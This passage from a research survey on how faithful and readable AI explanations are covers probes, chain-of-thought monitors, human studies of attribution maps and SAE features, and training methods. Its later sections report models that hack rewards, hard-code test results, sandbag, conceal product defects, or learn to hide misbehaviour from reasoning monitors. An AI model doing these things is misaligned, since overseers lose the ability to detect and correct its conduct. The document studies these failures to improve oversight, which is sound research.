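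The researchers first tested whether the written analyses reflected the model's computation. They trained probes to detect from the activations whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread text it had already written, and simple classifiers given only the text did about as well. In 170 of the 200 cases, that text was an explanation written after the reasoning block. The probes therefore show that the model represented what it was reading, which isn't evidence of how it had reached its verdict.

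The researchers got better evidence by intervening on the model's activations. While the model wrote a new analysis, they held its activations at their average value along the direction that the probe used to detect "identifies a vulnerability". The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they did the same with each of five random directions. In 13 of the 27 cases where the original analysis identified a vulnerability, the new one did not.

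This suggests that the model was using something related to the step it had written down. The evidence is modest, since the difference from random directions was borderline (p = 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the missing step). The scoring program also couldn't read a verdict from both versions in 23 of the 59 cases, so it couldn't have counted a change in those cases.

The monitor was the jury of three language models, which also had the reference answer. This table compares the jury's verdicts on DeepSeek-14B's analyses with a human reviewer's.

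| Human verdict | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (16) | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Partially correct (12) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct (31) | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The jury agreed with the reviewer 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always voting "correct". Its "correct" verdicts were more reliable than that overall figure suggests, as the reviewer agreed with 14 of the 17. When the jury gave its harshest verdict, "incorrect", the reviewer agreed only 4 times out of 15, the same rate as picking analyses at random.

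The 42% figure also doesn't measure the jury's accuracy on ordinary cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately included unusually many cases that the monitor got wrong. When they scored only whether the jury could separate correct analyses from all others, it was right 66% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A jury with models from three different companies reached 71%, which was significant before any correction for multiple tests.

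The jury had the information it needed to judge better. A second expert who saw exactly the same material agreed moderately with the first reviewer, while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them. When stricter instructions required the jury to quote code as evidence, it rejected nearly everything. Overseers who took the jury's poor results as a sign of unfaithful reasoning might have tried to improve the reasoning when they needed a better monitor.

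In the second experiment, Li and colleagues added a supposed Stanford professor's opinion to 398 multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-14B chose the professor's wrong answer on 112 of them, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. The monitor, GPT-5.4, then read 22 examples, including 11 in which the hint had changed the answer, and classified all 22 correctly. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be as low as about 85%.

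GPT-5.4 also had the answer key. Every changed case ended with the professor's answer and every unchanged case ended with the right one, so the rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

To find out how the hint worked inside the model, the researchers copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. They measured how much of the right answer's lead over the hinted answer came back:

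R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

m is the right answer's lead in the model's internal scores. If the right answer leads by 4 without the hint, trails by 2 with it and leads by 1 after the copying, then R = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. If one part of the network carries the hint's influence, copying activations there should restore more of the lead in cases the hint changed than in similar cases it didn't change.

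Only one of the seven analyses found such a difference. It searched 24 token positions in each of six layers, and the best of those 144 results is likely to look promising by chance. The effect disappeared in the follow-up tests. The influence may be spread over much of the network, or these methods may be unable to find it. About 73% of the examples examined mentioned the professor, but this doesn't show that the professor's opinion affected the answer in the way the model described.

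Neither experiment fully separates the two properties, because the first doesn't prove that the reasoning was faithful and the second doesn't prove that it was unfaithful. But together they show that a monitor can fail because of its own limitations, and that it can succeed without help from the reasoning.

### What a successful prediction supports

Li and colleagues propose that researchers name the property they tested and mark each step from the evidence to the conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their example is a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that the model defers to false claims from authorities. The second experiment would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers to similar questions, but not showing students the tutor's reasoning as an account of how it reached an answer.

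The restriction to similar questions is important. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants from certain postcodes, but its explanations mention only low income. Anyone who reads the explanations will predict the model's decisions well in a city where those postcodes are poor, but will often be wrong in a city where some of them are rich. Testing another 10,000 applicants from the first city would make the explanations look more reliable without revealing the problem. The bank needs to test applicants for whom income and postcode point to different decisions, such as high earners from the rejected postcodes.

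These cases are harder to find when nobody has thought of the alternative explanation. A model that was trying to hide something would make them harder still to find, because it might behave as its explanations suggest whenever it suspected a test. Mayne and colleagues studied models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether the results would hold for models that did. METR's results held when it prompted models to disguise their reasoning, though METR describes this pressure as modest.

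Li and colleagues expect monitors that use newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to improve on the jury's results. But they point out that checking a monitor against human verdicts stops working once the monitor may be better than the humans. Researchers then need other evidence. For instance, if a monitor reports that a security hole is real, someone can run the attack and see whether it works.

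## Studies of people reading explanations

Language models did most of the reading in the tests so far, although readability is about how well people understand an explanation. The models used neuron labels to predict activations, searched chains of thought for signs of cheating, and compared NLA descriptions with conversations. People may notice different things and make different mistakes.

In some studies, participants say whether an explanation is clear, but they can find it clear and still misread it. A task with a right answer, such as deciding whether a classifier has made a mistake, can reveal the misreading.

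### Checking a classifier with an attribution map

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw an attribution map, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images with the same label whose activations in a late layer of the classifier were most similar to the photograph's.

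The classifier labeled one third of the images correctly and another third incorrectly. The researchers had altered the remaining third almost invisibly to fool it. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
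| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The object map is a control, like the random networks in earlier tests, because it contains no information about the classifier. On ImageNet, the two real attribution maps did not help people significantly more than the object map did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone. Rejecting every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on the dogs.

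The maps seem to help more on unaltered ImageNet photographs, when results are weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs. A rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 81% of the time. People shown only the confidence score were right 85% of the time, and people shown the best map were right 89% of the time. But the map of the most prominent object also improved accuracy, so some of the help may have come from pointing people to the right part of the picture.

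The similar images could be more useful because they help people spot wrong labels. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of real lorikeets let people see that the colours were wrong, whereas a heat map tends to highlight the bird whether or not the label is right. Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task. The six with similar images averaged 77%, compared with 68% for the five with Grad-CAM maps.

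In a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful to people. They cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which people looking for faults in models relied mostly on the predicted labels and paid little attention to the maps.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each in *HIVE*. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanation. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easy to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, chooses the class with the highest total, and shows the evidence in a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches they learned from training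 photographs.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | Birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66% | 64% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, which is about chance. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, people identified it 54% of the time when the classifier was wrong. So people learned something about the classifier from the maps, but this may have drawn them towards its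 mistakes.

More surprisingly, people had trouble predicting BagNet's choices from its heat maps. BagNet always chooses the class whose map contains the most evidence, so people only had to pick the strongest of four maps. They did this 50% of the time when the classifier was right and 30% when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked much alike. BagNet's maps are faithful by design, but people couldn't read them accurately, which counts against the usual view that heat maps are readable at a glance.

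The results for the other two classifiers are less certain because *HIVE* simplified their explanations considerably. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity values these classifiers use.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that names the highlighted parts. A language model lists visual features of a class, such as a yellow beak. Another program finds those features in photographs, and the method then maps how much each one contributed to the prediction.

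Fifty-eight people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and tried to find the matching concept among five candidates from the same class. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, two earlier concept methods. People considered 62% of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched few of them correctly, so whether they found a concept recognisable was a poor guide to whether they understood it.

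Elisha and colleagues measured faithfulness without people, mostly by deleting and restoring parts of images. ConEx did better than ACE and MCD on those tests as well, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between faithfulness and readability. But the participants never used the explanations to judge or predict the classifier, and they didn't compare ConEx with ordinary heat maps. Nobody yet knows whether ConEx would help people catch mistakes.

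### Following a chain of thought

People who read a chain of thought may be wrong about which sentences mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 university graduates and 50 questions. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B as they solved easy school mathematics problems.

The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning, had the model rewrite a later target sentence, and checked whether the target's meaning changed. Each question showed people the target and four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target's meaning when deleted. As a hint, people also saw the beginning of the rewritten sentence.

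Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither familiarity with AI nor time spent on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what to find first instead. A reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that restated the distance.

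This example also shows that a sentence can supply information without being necessary, which limits the test. The model could still find the distance in the original problem after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. The test also left out the sentence immediately before the target, which readers might often have chosen, and it measured changes in the next sentence rather than in the final answer. So the 29% is good evidence that people can't predict what a model will write after a deletion, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

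People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen's. A score below chance suggests that readers were looking for the wrong kind of sentence, perhaps choosing statements of fact when remarks about what to do next had more effect. It would be useful to repeat the test on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, where deleting an intermediate result should change the answer.

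Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning that helps a model is also clear to people. They trained four small language models on questions about which events overlapped in time, using four kinds of reasoning text. One hundred people, 25 for each kind, read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

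Training on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people liked that reasoning least. When people rated the statement "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", R1's reasoning scored 3.5, compared with 4.5 for summaries of it and 4.3 for explanations written after the answer. Correct steps that a program had extracted from the given facts scored 4.8, although training on them gave some of the least accurate models. People also found R1's reasoning much more demanding to read, rating it 4.7 compared with 2.9 for the summaries.

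These ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether people understood what they read. Its "faithfulness" questions were about whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the given facts, which people can judge without knowing how the model computed its answer. The program's steps didn't come from a model's reasoning, yet they scored 4.9 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, so that rating measures plausibility.

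The preference for summaries is a problem for oversight, because a summary can hide the original's doubts and changes of direction.

### Naming and using SAE features

Most human studies of SAE features test whether a rater can see a pattern. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described features and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Random SAE features averaged 53, while features that the researchers had found to matter in two tasks averaged 62 for one task and 82 for the other. The workers rated SAE features significantly higher than neurons.

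Other studies used fewer or more specialised raters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five people rate 150 features from one language model and seven people rate 192 from another. The raters did not know which SAE each feature came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters in a similar study and found little difference between three SAE designs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors were the only raters, and they acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students without specialist knowledge to reduce bias, and they answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for each feature.

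These ratings don't show that the rater saw the right pattern. Anyone who saw the neuron labelled "days of the week" fire on "Wednesday" would probably have answered "Yes", even though it did not fire on "Thursday" elsewhere.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter task, in which participants looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature, described what the photographs had in common, and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to parts of new ones. A language model did the same task using written descriptions of the image patches.

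| Feature | Average for people | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| "Water" | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activity. Most people named the concept correctly but found it harder to predict the feature's activity. Six of the 20 test images didn't activate the feature at all. The seven people, out of 16, who recognised all or nearly all of those images had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A correct label can therefore be too vague to help people predict when a feature will activate.

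Chiaburu and colleagues take the results as support for using a language model in place of people, since the two tended to do well on the same images (correlation 0.62). That comparison used only 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model also did better than the people on both features, so an automatic score may overstate how well a person could use the same feature. Two features are too few to show whether a language model can replace people in these studies or whether its scores are generally too high.

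Few studies seem to have asked people to predict a model's output from its features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), crowdworkers guessed an image classifier's predictions correctly 63% of the time after seeing five of the features it used for a class and their weights. Those were the classifier's ordinary features, not an SAE's. The closest test for language models is by Boggust and colleagues, who gave 24 experts a feature's label and asked them to write phrases that would activate the feature. There is even less evidence for activation verbalisers, because the main tests of what their descriptions convey used language models as readers, not people.

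### When people can see the whole model

A simple enough model needs no separate explanation, because people can look at the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the model helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model based on facts such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment.

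People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, where the model was usually more accurate than they were, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

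In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared again when people were warned that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. If so, the problem was more about attention than excessive trust, and there are simple ways to reduce it. Reviewers can make a judgement before seeing the explanation, and software can flag unusual cases.

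The weights were completely faithful and, for the two-fact model, easy to read, but they didn't make people better at catching a mistake.

### Should explanations be convincing?

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by its plausibility, meaning how well it matches what a person would say. For example, they measure how much of a heat map falls inside a box that someone drew around the object in an image. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with numerical evaluations used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The 2023 paper argues that researchers should stop treating plausibility as a goal.

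There are several objections to judging explanations by how plausible people find them. People can understand explanations they find implausible. If a saliency map shows that a classifier recognises dogs by the grass around them, the reader learns something useful because the explanation looks wrong. People and models can also reach decisions differently, so a person's reasons aren't the right standard for judging an explanation of a model. The most serious objection is that a method that makes every explanation more convincing will also make people accept more of the model's wrong predictions.

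A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a classifier that chooses between two answers is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts or rejects each prediction. If every explanation is convincing, the person accepts everything and the pair is right 80% of the time, so the person adds nothing. Let a be the share of right predictions the person accepts and b the share of wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is

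0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

This is above 80% only if 1 − b is more than four times 1 − a, so the person must reject wrong predictions more than four times as often as right ones. In *HIVE*, people with ProtoPNet's explanations rejected 46% of wrong predictions and 27% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.7. They had to judge without class names, so people with more information might do better, but the ratio would have to more than double.

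Automatic measures of plausibility don't predict usefulness well either. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three common measures of whether a map highlights the right object with how accurately people judged the label. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were near zero. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship. Their participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

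In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared explanation methods for text classifiers with experts' annotations. LIME and Shapley values did better than other methods on both faithfulness and plausibility, so researchers don't necessarily have to give up one to get the other.

That result is compatible with the criticism. If a classifier has learned to rely on the same words as an expert, a faithful explanation will also look sensible to the expert. But if it has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation should look strange, and choosing the method with the more plausible explanations would hide the shortcut. Plausibility is therefore least reliable as a test of faithfulness for classifiers that use shortcuts, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

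The critics suggest keeping plausibility as an intermediate measure, by checking whether explanations are more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. By that standard, ProtoPNet's gap of 20 percentage points on birds is much better than Grad-CAM's gap of 5, even though people found the two methods' explanations of right predictions about equally convincing.

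## Training experiments that change readability or faithfulness

The people in these studies could not change the explanations they were given. Developers have more control, because training affects both how a model writes and how closely its answers depend on what it has written. Training can also change either of these unintentionally.

### Illegible reasoning

When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward only the answer, so nothing directly keeps the text before it truthful or even readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that this training encourages faithful reasoning. His view, also a guess, conflicts with the hypothesis mentioned earlier that rule-based rewards make reasoning more faithful.

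Training can make a model's reasoning harder to read. The online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* gives "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of the kind of phrase that OpenAI's o3 learned to write in its reasoning. Such text might be a shorthand that helps the model, in which case overseers are missing part of the computation, or it might be useless drift. The person who gave the example favours drift, because repeating a word is inefficient and nothing in training rewarded o3 for keeping to a human style.

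In 2025, Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote illegible reasoning too. He ran it three times on each of 100 GPQA-Diamond science questions, without the answer options, and had GPT-4o grade how hard the reasoning was to read. Anyone can run R1, and Jose used a copy hosted by the company Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using Jose's code and a copy hosted by another company, Novita.

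| | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Illegibility of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Illegibility of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Hard questions alone don't explain the garbled text. On the questions where Jose's run had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, it answered 78% incorrectly, compared with 48% for the rerun. Targon's copy probably had a fault that harmed both the writing and the answers. Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had marked down some text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using language models to detect it.

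It is still unclear whether illegible text helps models reach the right answer. Jose points out that it could help, but less than clear text would. When he sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, though on many individual questions legible reasoning did noticeably better or worse. The rerun can't show whether illegible text helps, because it compares two copies of the model. Jose tested this more directly by making a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, and accuracy dropped sharply. He still thinks the models were using the illegible parts to some extent, despite the problem with the hosted copy. Nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish contributed little, but calls this a hunch and did not test it.

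Before attributing an open model's strange reasoning to the model itself, an auditor should check that the hosted copy is as accurate as it should be.

### Better descriptions, worse writing

As natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train, their explanations become more informative but less well written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where the researchers could anticipate what an activation contained. Scores rose during training, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The writing steadily got worse, which didn't surprise the researchers because the reward has no term for writing quality.

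A hidden code in the descriptions would be a worse problem than clumsy prose. The two networks could learn to store information in the choice of synonyms or the order of the points, and a person reading the description wouldn't know. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased some descriptions, shuffled the bullet points in others and translated others into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the networks had been relying on exact wording or order, the rebuilt activations would have become much worse. But the share of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training continued.

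Deleting contradictory claims to make the descriptions coherent did much more damage, as did cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences. The researchers attribute the damage to lost information, which is reasonable for the short summaries. The result for contradictions is more surprising because it suggests that they were helping. For instance, three different wrong names for a singer, as in an earlier example, may together signal to the reconstructor that the activation concerns an unfamiliar person's name. If so, removing the contradiction would make the description clearer to a reader but lower its score.

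The tests could also miss a code in the choice of claims. If the verbaliser mentioned a king whenever an activation was about dates, that mention would survive paraphrasing, shuffling and translation. The results are therefore good evidence against a code in the wording, but weaker evidence that each claim means what it appears to mean.

### Pressure on the text

Baker and colleagues (2025) tried penalising a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. According to the summary of their result in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to see. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, but it loses task reward only if it stops cheating.

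Google later produced an example by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes the accident, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The measurements come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

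| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Someone who measured hacking by counting these mentions would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

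At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% fall in vocabulary may therefore have come from the model discussing its hacks more briefly or in milder terms. This change would weaken a monitor that looks for particular words more than one that follows the argument.

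Google gives this accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But supervising only the output can have a similar effect. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which it led to obscure reasoning, even on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports another unexpected case. Its experiments used a common safeguard, a penalty for writing text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. A plausible explanation is that the original model was unlikely to hack or to admit hacking, so the penalty discouraged both, but hacking earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty and admitting it earned none. A similar penalty keeps NLA descriptions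 in readable English, but it does not ensure that they are true.

### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models from the GPT-4 family to write readable solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it became very accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions difficult to check.

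They then turned training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The prover was randomly assigned a helpful or a sneaky role. It got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with a wrong one in the sneaky role. In each new round, the verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the prover then had to convince the improved verifier.

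Training includes the sneaky role because a prover that only had to be convincing could learn to write plausible nonsense. The verifier must learn to spot flaws well enough that clear, correct work is the easiest way to convince it.

Although people took no part in the training, they became more accurate over successive rounds at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, whose mistakes became more subtle. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at fooling people.

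After training, the helpful prover was more accurate than before but less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, and it narrowed in later rounds.

They also distinguish legibility from an accurate account of how the prover reasoned, which their training does not take into account. A prover could find an answer by one method and write a tidy solution using another, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But a tidy solution could be worse than a messy one if the reader wants to know whether the model took a forbidden shortcut.

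### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues try to make a model's reasoning more informative about what the model will do. Their training increases I(O; Z | X), the conditional mutual information between the output O and the chain of thought Z given the prompt X. This measures how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning beyond what they can learn from the prompt.

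To estimate it, they have the model respond to the same prompt n times. They take each output oᵢ and compare its probability after its own reasoning zᵢ with its average probability after all n pieces of reasoning:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model assigns and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose there are two responses, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other response's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after both, the reward would be zero, so reasoning that could have come before any answer gets no reward.

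Anwar and colleagues make two additions to this reward. First, they give the same reward to the most informative quarter of the responses to each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. Second, they limit how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can move from those of the original model, to guard against private codes. Without this limit, a model could raise its reward by beginning with "Hmm" before one answer and "Well" before another, which would be informative only to the model itself. The limit penalizes the model if "Hmm" starts to predict the answer when it did not in the original model.

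The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one. It also doesn't require anyone to specify the bad behaviour in advance, which is useful when overseers don't know what to look for.

The researchers first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less open. One was Qwen2.5-7B, trained to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. Another was GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent. It had learned to conceal product defects from made-up documents, and further documents had described a monitor and the threat of shutdown. The model began to disguise its reasoning, although none of the documents contained an example of this.

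| | Coding: before | Coding: after | Support: before | Support: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, or denials of a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Much of the improvement in coding came from the model hacking less. Before the repair, about 85% of its attempts were hacks that the monitor missed, compared with about 17% afterwards. The fall in hacking alone would have reduced the figure to 26%, with the monitor catching the same share of hacks as before. Anwar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping reasoning between the two versions of the model. The repaired version did better mainly because it wrote reasoning that the old version would also have turned into correct code. They call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing.

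Without the limit on private codes, the monitor caught more of the hacks in coding (54.5%), but it raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other programs, compared with 3.9% with the limit, and far fewer programs really worked. Longer reasoning can't explain the gains, because a model rewarded for writing just as much had only 3.9% of its hacks caught.

The third repair was less effective. Developers often train models to reason more briefly, which saves money but can make the models leave out steps. After such training, GPT-OSS-120B's score for its reasoning on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale that combines completeness and legibility. The repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the loss, and rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well.

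Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models with nothing obviously wrong. They trained a small model related to DeepSeek-R1 on three collections of harmful requests, then had monitors read part of its reasoning and predict whether the response would be unsafe. For one monitor, balanced accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

There is some evidence that the reasoning also became more faithful. In the coding and customer-support experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more after training than before. The original coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the expected test results. After training, the description more often matched the program. But on the harmful requests, the reasoning influenced the outcome no more than before. In a separate test on ethical questions with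 a hint, the share of responses in which at least one passage clearly moved the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap widely.

Nobody knows yet whether the gains would last if a model were trained further or acted to undermine them. A developer who trained first for informative reasoning and then for brevity might lose much of the benefit.

Other recent methods give the model more direct feedback. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) has a fixed judge read the reasoning without the answer and predict whether a specified behaviour will follow. The model gains 4 points when the judge correctly predicts the behaviour, loses 2 when the judge is wrong, and gets nothing when the judge correctly predicts that the behaviour won't occur. In the experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the behaviour is giving any valid but incorrect answer. A model can therefore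 score higher by openly preparing a wrong answer than by giving a right one. The paper acknowledges that its training doesn't guarantee general accuracy. Anwar and colleagues avoid rewards of this type partly because an earlier attempt to reward a monitor's accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a method for cases where developers have rewarded the wrong thing by mistake and may not know what the mistake is. The method uses the model's responses and scores from throughout training to generate descriptions of what the reward seems to favour, then looks for one that helps a model which hasn't yet learned the behaviour to score higher. Developers then train the model to state that description in its reasoning. This could alert an overseer to an unknown fault in the reward. But the description comes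 from outside the model, so the model stating it doesn't prove that it was the model's own reason.

### Models built to be explained

All of these methods leave the network itself as hard to read as before. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when decisions have serious consequences, developers should design models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. It gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where they might do so. A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a separate explanation can differ from its model, as Eshbaugh's linear copies did. But readability alone doesn't guarantee good oversight, since the people who could see the apartment-price model's weights were worse at correcting its mistake.

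The usual objection to readable models is that they don't scale. A person can read a formula with eight inputs, but no one has written a readable formula that can both translate Finnish and debug software. Two recent projects have measured the tradeoffs of making language models more readable.

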